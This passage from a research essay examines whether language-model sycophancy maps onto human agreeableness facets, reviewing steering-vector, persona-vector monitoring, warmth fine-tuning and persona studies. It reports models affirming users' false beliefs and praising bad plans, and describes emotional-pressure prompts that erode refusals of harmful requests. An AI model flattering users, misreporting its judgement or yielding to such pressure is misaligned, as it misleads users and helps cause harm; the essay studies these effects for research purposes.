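and each vector has a length of √2, so the cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The traits have only their tone in common, but they look substantially related.

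Liveliness could easily have caused the overlap. Extraverted people in text tend to be lively, and so is an assistant that calls a business plan exciting. When people rated chatbots for Rehani and colleagues, excitement was a separate factor from agreement and obsequiousness. The researchers expect more varied examples to reduce this kind of overlap.

Similarity between vectors is also weak evidence about cause and effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with one trait's vector still changed the model's choices on other traits, even though the vectors were almost perpendicular, and two similar vectors might affect behaviour in different ways. A better test would be to steer a model towards extraversion and count how often it gives up a correct answer or praises a bad plan. If steering only made the model use more exclamation marks, extraversion would be a poor explanation of sycophancy.

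The same researchers also propose a test based on facets. They suggest that one kind of sycophancy combines flexibility and sentimentality with low curiosity, and predict that adding this combination to a model will make it agree more with emotionally charged statements. They also predict that adding social self-esteem, patience and low modesty together will produce strategic agreement with praise. If both predictions held, sycophancy would have at least two personality profiles rather than belonging to a single trait.

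### Tracking traits during training

Researchers can also use steering vectors to monitor changes in a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method from Chen and colleagues that needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated process uses the description to extract activations for the trait, and the vector is the difference between two averages. According to Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found vectors for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up, and used them to monitor and steer these traits.

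Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways that nobody intended. To detect this, a developer can compare the model's average activations before and after training:

movement along v = (average h after − average h before) · v / |v|

A positive result for sycophancy means the model has shifted toward sycophancy, perhaps before users notice. Subtracting the vector while the model generates text can counteract an unwanted change, but it doesn't alter the model's weights.

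Measuring this movement for both sycophancy and malice would help to distinguish flattery that comes from softness from manipulative flattery. If training a model to praise bad plans moved it towards sycophancy alone, the praise would look like a fairly isolated habit. If it also moved the model towards malice, the developer should be more worried about how the model would treat the rival firm's owner. The two vectors would need to not share a tone, because otherwise the model would appear to move along both whenever its tone changed.

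The textbook also mentions later work that uses one vector for each end of each Big Five trait and combines the vectors arithmetically. Separate vectors for agreeable and antagonistic behaviour make sense here, because an assistant can stop flattering users without becoming hostile to them.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* provides the best evidence that sycophancy has separate parts. It compares agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise of the user. The questions covered sums and simple facts, and the model answered them correctly when no user had offered an opinion, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer.

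In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for agreement with true claims and with false claims were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in its early layers and whether the claim is true only in later ones. The vector for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

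This bears on whether sycophantic agreement is a kind of insincerity. The model's activations differ between repeating the user's incorrect answer of 5 and agreeing with a correct answer, so at some level it distinguishes the two cases. A person would need to make that distinction in order to lie, but making it does not show that the model is lying. The activations might encode only that the sum is wrong, and the researchers leave open how false agreement relates to honesty and deception.

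In Qwen3-30B, steering false agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9. False agreement could also be steered separately on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the unsteered model had endorsed the user's misinformation about half the time.

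The evidence about praise is weaker. The researchers added compliments such as "You are fantastic" to answers whether or not the user was right, so that praise and agreement would be unrelated in their examples. This was a good test of whether the model can represent the two separately, but they may still tend to occur together in ordinary conversations. The compliments were also about the user, and the researchers did not distinguish sincere from insincere praise. Praising a loss-making business plan is more complicated, because the assistant has to misjudge the plan or misreport its judgement.

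To link these separate vectors to the human facets, researchers would need to find that the models or personas that give in most also flatter a little less than average, as compliant people do.

### Differences between models

Even agreement may not be a single behavior. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) separated giving in about a fact from adopting a user's opinion. In their conversations, the assistant first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The human compliance facet describes a similar situation, which the conformity experiments on people left out.

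The results differed between the two models. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion vector changed it by 11.

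Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama more by steering with separate vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy than with a single vector for both. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy they could reach without spoiling too many answers was 14% with the single vector and 7% with separate vectors. For factual sycophancy, the improvement was smaller, from 11% to 9%.

The difference between the two models is also a problem for the idea that models inherit one structure of agreeableness from human writing. Sycophancy is unified in one model and divided in the other, though both learned from enormous amounts of human text. Correlations between human traits seem to vary less, since the correlation between compassion and politeness was almost the same in Oregon and Canada. This comparison is loose, because a cosine similarity within a model is not a correlation across people. With only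 two models, the difference could also partly reflect the examples, since each model wrote its own replies and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain misleading features despite their controls. If the difference holds up in more models, developers will have to find out how sycophancy divides in each one before deciding what to remove.

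## Experiments that change an assistant's personality

Language models trained to be warmer made more mistakes and became somewhat more sycophantic, but they still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. We would expect this result if warmth in models resembled compassion in people, and it is the best experimental support for the comparison so far. Another experiment suggests that a sycophantic model's refusals weaken when the user pleads. No published experiment has trained the facets of agreeableness separately, so most of the predictions remain untested.

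### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from 1,617 real conversations that people had donated. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts, then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten answers: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

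To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers calculated whether their answers were more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer. The models then answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions, and conspiracy theories. In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned their mood, their feelings about the model, the stakes, or a wrong answer they believed.

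The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

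Only part of the 11-point increase for false beliefs is sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives results for each model that can be used to separate sycophancy from the general increase in errors. Averaged over the models and the kinds of message, the warm models made 7.1 points more errors than the originals when the user stated no belief, and about 10.4 points more when the user stated a false one. So warmth increased the models' tendency to follow the user by only about 3 points. The researchers' summary that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief appears to include the general increase in errors as well.

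The effect of sadness also varied between models. When the user was sad, the gap between the warm and original versions grew from 9.7 to 20.8 points for Qwen-32B and also grew for both Llama models. But it shrank from 15.1 to 9.2 points for Mistral-Small and from 4.1 to 2.3 for GPT-4o.

These results resemble the human essay experiments, in which students inflated their ratings more for a bereaved writer. However, the inflated ratings might have comforted the writer, while a wrong answer to a trivia question comforts nobody. Compassion could explain why a warm model confirms a sad user's false belief, but not why it makes more mistakes when the user has expressed no belief. One possible but untested explanation is that the models learned to write like a chatty friend, and people writing that way are less precise than encyclopedias.

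### Alternative explanations

Neither a loss of ability nor shorter answers fully explain the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

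The most useful control showed that fine-tuning by itself was not the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained "cold" versions of three of the models on answers that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These versions kept their accuracy or improved, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

The cold models' results also suggest that facts lost in the warm rewrites don't explain how the warm models performed. The researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals, and if GPT-4o had softened a fact in 2% of the answers, a sample of 50 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including none of those answers. But according to the earlier version, the researchers made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold answers would be missing most of the same facts, and the cold models still did well.

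Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. With these instructions, Llama-70B answered plain questions 4.4 points *more* accurately. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may depend on how developers make a model warm.

The researchers may have trained more than warmth. They instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, to offer reassurance, and to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. Cheng and colleagues count emotional validation as social sycophancy, so to some extent the researchers trained one kind of sycophancy and found that another kind increased. The result is still informative, because the researchers did not instruct GPT-4o to agree with false claims. But it leaves open whether a model could learn, as good nurses do, to be kind without validating everything.

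Some of the warm answers also sound more deferential than kind. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for the correction and gave the wrong name. Each test was a single message, so there had been no earlier mix-up. In terms of human personality, the training seems to have mixed compassion with compliance.

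### Refusals after warmth training

Ibrahim and colleagues measured refusals with AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions. The warm and original models refused them at similar rates. This supports the first prediction, that making a model warmer makes it more sycophantic but no more likely to help with harmful requests.

The support is weaker than it looks because the training data included refusals. The researchers drew equally from six kinds of conversation, and they made refusals one of the six to avoid accidentally teaching the models to stop refusing. But this also trained the models to refuse warmly. A model trained only on warm help might refuse less.

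AdvBench may also miss a small change. If a model already refuses nearly every request on the test, a slight weakening won't show in its score. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, disagreed with each of two human raters about 8% of the time, so grading errors could also hide a difference of a few points. The researchers added sadness to trivia questions but do not report adding it to harmful requests. A tearful request for help injuring a business rival would be a more relevant test of a warm model than the same request made without emotion.

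Warmth did change how often some models refused medical questions. The original Llama-70B declined to answer 633 times, the cold version 710 times and the warm version 50 times. Llama-8B's refusals fell similarly, from 708 to 56, while the warm versions of Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B declined slightly more often. These counts come from a search for phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI", so part of the change may be in the wording. Still, the warm Llama models seem more willing to answer questions the originals avoided. That might be good or bad for users, but a test of openly harmful requests would not detect it.

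### Less sycophancy without firmer refusals

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) made models less sycophantic, then checked whether the models refused harmful requests more often.

First they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, to look for sycophancy in three Qwen models. They chose the feature that was most active in sycophantic answers compared with independent ones. Then they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. They added the sycophancy feature to the model's activations during this training and removed it afterwards.

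Adding sycophancy in order to reduce it sounds backwards. It works because training changes a model only as much as it needs to in order to imitate the examples. If the researchers supply part of the sycophancy from outside, the model has less to learn. In their simplified account, adding an amount β changes what the model learns by

−β × w / (w + ρ)

where w is how strongly training pulls the model towards the examples and ρ is how strongly the model resists change. With β = 4, w = 3 and ρ = 1, the model learns 3 units less sycophancy, and that reduction remains when the outside supply stops.

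In the largest model, this reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from about 86% to 33%, but the refusal rate on 296 harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and the refusal rate fell by 7.1 points. When the researchers instead subtracted the feature during training, the models became more sycophantic, but their refusal rates barely changed.

So a model's sycophancy is a poor predictor of how it responds to a plain harmful request. This fits Baek and colleagues' finding that sycophancy training hardly increased other kinds of misbehaviour. We would also expect this result if developers' separate refusal training were the whole explanation, so it does not favour the personality account in particular.

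The results were different when Wang, Zou and Wu added a few sentences of pressure from the user to each harmful request. In one version, the user says that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. In another, the user says that other assistants hide behind refusals but this one seemed more understanding. The table compares models with ordinary sycophancy training first to the original models, and then to models that had the sycophancy feature added during training.

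| Model | Refusals under pressure lost through ordinary sycophancy training | Refusals regained by adding the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.8 points | 17.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.3 points | 14.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 27.7 points | 26.4 points |

A sycophantic model may therefore be harmless only until a user makes refusing seem unkind. We might expect a person high in compliance to fail in the same way. AdvBench would not have revealed this failure.

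However, this evidence has two main problems. First, every added passage also told the model to answer directly, and most told it not to refuse or judge, so the models may have just followed those instructions. The researchers did not test the instructions without the emotional appeal, which would have separated the two effects. Second, harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of situation the researchers used to define sycophancy, and complying counted as the sycophantic answer. The training may therefore have taught some harmful compliance directly.

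The recovery is also less certain than the loss. The researchers describe its training settings as exploratory, and these differ between the models. In the test without pressure, adding random features sometimes improved refusals as much as adding the sycophancy feature did.

A more direct approach is to train a model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that this could reduce sycophancy and, in separate experiments, compliance with harmful requests.

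### Agreeable and disagreeable personas

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* changes personality with a prompt instead of training. The researchers wrote 275 short personas, including a monk who prays for an end to suffering and an investor who buys struggling factories to strip their assets. Thirteen small models played each persona and responded to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question like "Don't you agree?". The models also completed an agreeableness questionnaire about each persona.

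In nine models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, and in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation reached 0.87. Correlation doesn't measure the size of a difference, though, and the difference in Llama was modest. The more agreeable half of its personas agreed 9.1% of the time, and the less agreeable half 1.0%.

The same applies to the negative correlation in GPT-OSS 20B. Its more agreeable personas agreed 39.5% of the time and its less agreeable ones 41.0%. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B had weaker negative correlations.

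The most surprising result is that even the more agreeable half of the personas was less sycophantic than the model with no persona, in each of the nine models where agreeableness correlated with sycophancy. Llama with no persona agreed 36% of the time, about four times as often as it did with agreeable personas. If an assistant's sycophancy came only from an agreeable character, that character would have to be much more agreeable than most of the therapists and monks in the study. It seems more likely that something else also makes the default assistant agree. Perhaps training rewarded agreement directly, or perhaps a model without a persona has no opinions that would lead it to disagree.

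The personas' opinions also complicate the study, because the investor and the monk differ in politics and values as well as in agreeableness. If the investor rejects a proposal to abolish school grades, the reason may be its views on education rather than its agreeableness. To measure sycophancy separately, the researchers could have presented each persona with both an opinion and its opposite. A sycophantic persona would agree with both.

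The questionnaire covered the four facets the researchers considered relevant to sycophancy: trust, altruism, cooperation (the IPIP name for compliance) and sympathy. It left out modesty and straightforwardness. Straightforwardness is the facet that concerns flattery, so the study can't show whether sycophantic personas are insincere.

Two of the study's other numbers are unreliable. The researchers define a "trait-truthfulness gap" as

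(persona's sycophancy − default sycophancy) × (1 + persona's agreeableness)

The formula makes agreeableness part of the result. Suppose two personas behave identically, and both are 10 points more sycophantic than the default. If one has an agreeableness of 0.2 and the other 0.8, their gaps are 0.12 and 0.18. If both were 10 points less sycophantic, the formula would make the more agreeable one look more truthful. The gap therefore can't be evidence that agreeableness makes a persona less truthful. The other number is the abstract's largest effect size, d = 2.33 for SmolLM3 3B. The paper's tables give 0.46 for that model and at most 1.28 for any model. The two halves of SmolLM3's personas differed by about 5 points, with a spread of 12, so 0.46 is the right figure.

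The study's data could show whether agreeable personas are sycophantic but harmless in roughly the proposal's sense, a question the paper doesn't discuss. Two of the study's 33 categories of opinion are about illegal activities and users who want revenge. The personas would fit the description if they agreed more about diets and schools but not about revenge. The researchers have published a breakdown by category, so checking this should not take long.

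Personas can also change what a model refuses. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, the models followed more harmful requests than they did without a persona, and refused more harmless ones. Over about a hundred exchanges, their refusals of harmful requests moved back towards the default. So a persona may make a model both less sycophantic and less harmless, although these results are weak evidence about personas such as monks and therapists, because so many of the characters were villains.

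### Agreeableness in a game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ten-round games against simple programmed opponents. The researchers first gave each model a Big Five questionnaire. All three scored about 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.7. The researchers then put each model's scores in its prompt, either unchanged or with one score changed to 1 or 5.

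Agreeableness mattered more than any other trait. GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent when the prompt set their agreeableness to 1. At 5, GPT-4o cooperated more, even with an opponent who always defected and so took advantage of it. GPT-5 was harder to exploit.

The results for low agreeableness suggest exploitative behaviour, although Sakai and colleagues write that the models did not clearly show it. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a player who always defects wins 50 points to 0 over ten rounds, when both could have had 30 by cooperating. The researchers also argue that the models were not just matching the word "agreeableness" to cooperation, because their choices depended on the opponent. That is a fair point about most of the results, but at low agreeableness the two models treated every opponent alike.

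The game includes no flattery or harmful requests, and the researchers did not look at individual facets of agreeableness. The result gives some support to the idea that lowering agreeableness as a whole makes a model less kind. But defecting in a game is selfish rather than hostile, and some players would consider it good strategy.

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports a similar trade-off from steering models' internal activations. More agreeable models were easier to exploit, but they also lied less when they could talk to the other player before acting. This may be compatible with warm models confirming false beliefs, because in people, compassion increased lying on someone else's behalf but not lying for personal gain. Lying to an opponent in a game is for gain, while confirming a sad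 user's mistake is closer to a kind lie. The same distinction may hold for models, but no experiment has yet compared both kinds of lie in one model.

### How the predictions have fared

The table lists the five predictions from the human findings. The first appears in two parts because the evidence for them differs.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. More warmth brings more sycophancy | Five warm-trained models followed users' false beliefs more often, by about 3 points beyond their other errors | Supported |
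| 1b. More warmth does not bring more help with harm | The same models refused openly harmful requests as often as before, but their training included refusals | Supported for plain requests, untested under pressure |
| 2. Training in frankness reduces sycophancy without loss of care | Cold-trained models stayed accurate, but their training removed expressions of care and no test measured care itself | Untested |
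| 3. Lowering agreeableness as a whole brings hostility | Two models told that they were disagreeable stopped cooperating in a game | Untested in conversation |
| 4. Weakening politeness may also weaken rule-keeping | None | Untested |
| 5. A deferential assistant is most at risk when an authority asks for harm | Sycophancy training weakened refusals when a user pleaded, but no test involved an authority | Untested |

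The cold models come closest to a test of frankness. If a blunt style reduced sycophancy, cold training should have improved accuracy most when the user stated a false belief. In Llama-70B, it improved accuracy by 6.4 points with a false belief and by a similar 5.6 points without one. In Qwen-32B, it made little difference in either case. Sounding direct may not be enough to make a model disagree with a user who is wrong.

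The evidence on the fifth prediction slightly favours the rival view that a people-pleasing assistant defers to whoever is speaking. The users in Wang, Zou and Wu's experiment had no authority. Each appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment, and asked for a direct answer. But the experiment had no condition in which the system prompt approved the harmful request, so we cannot tell which kind of pressure is worse.

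None of these results contradicts the predictions, but this is partly because the experiments were not designed to test them. Each experiment changed a mixture of facets or a whole trait, only some measured both sycophancy and refusal, and none measured care.

### Training one facet at a time

The missing experiment would train models on each facet separately and measure their sycophancy, care and refusal. Most of the method already exists. Researchers could take one set of ordinary conversations, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and rewrite the answers to be higher or lower in a single facet. Six facets and two directions would give twelve versions, plus a thirteenth with neutral rewrites for comparison.

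The training examples should not include the situations used in the test. For example, to test whether frankness about films carries over to business plans, the examples should contain no business plans. They should also contain no harmful requests or refusals, since training on refusals could itself keep the assistant refusing. Leaving refusals out may make all thirteen versions less likely to refuse, but the neutral version would show by how much.

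The researchers would then need to check that the training changed the facet they intended. A questionnaire designed for humans is probably the wrong tool. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, had people rate conversational agents and found that a standard Big Five questionnaire was unreliable and produced factors that made no sense. Their own model separates honesty from agreeableness, as this experiment would also need to do. Giving the assistant concrete choices, as Liu and colleagues did with their models, would be a better check. The researchers should measure all six facets in every version, because an attempt to raise one could easily raise others.

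The tests themselves could look like this:

- **Sycophancy:** The user insists on a wrong answer, shows the model a bad plan, or describes a quarrel in which they behaved badly. Each test needs a twin in which the user is right, so that a model can't do well by disagreeing with everyone.
- **Care:** The user mentions that their savings are in the meal-delivery business, or that they have not slept for a week. Raters judge whether the model takes this into account, and score its tone separately.
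- **Refusal:** The model gets each harmful request in four forms: alone, with an emotional appeal, with a bare instruction to answer directly, and with the approval of the system prompt. It also gets harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, has pairs of this kind, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill a Python script (a running program).

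If training moves a model from one human-like character to another, the correlations implied by DeYoung and colleagues' data predict the side effects. The table shows the expected changes, in standard deviations.

| Training | Compliance | Straightforwardness | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise compliance by 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Raise straightforwardness by 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Raise altruism by 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1 |

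If training changes only a habit, every entry off the diagonal should be zero. The table is also symmetrical, which gives a second test. If raising compliance by one unit raises straightforwardness by 0.48, then raising straightforwardness by one unit should raise compliance by the same amount. If training a model to be frank made it less yielding, but training it to yield had no effect on its frankness, the side effects would be real but would not come from a human-like set of correlations.

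Training runs differ by chance, so each version of the assistant should be trained several times. If repeated runs of the same version varied by 0.3 standard deviations, about eight runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a side effect of 0.48 standard deviations. The experiment would take roughly a hundred runs, which is affordable for a small model. It would then need repeating on other models, since sycophancy was unified in Gemma but divided in Llama.

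The most important result for developers would be the row for straightforwardness. If frankness training reduced false praise while the model still noticed the user's savings and refused the pleading user, developers could use it with some confidence. If it also made the model more likely to give in, as the human correlations predict, they would have to train the model separately to stick to the correct answer when a user insists that 18 − 12 = 5.
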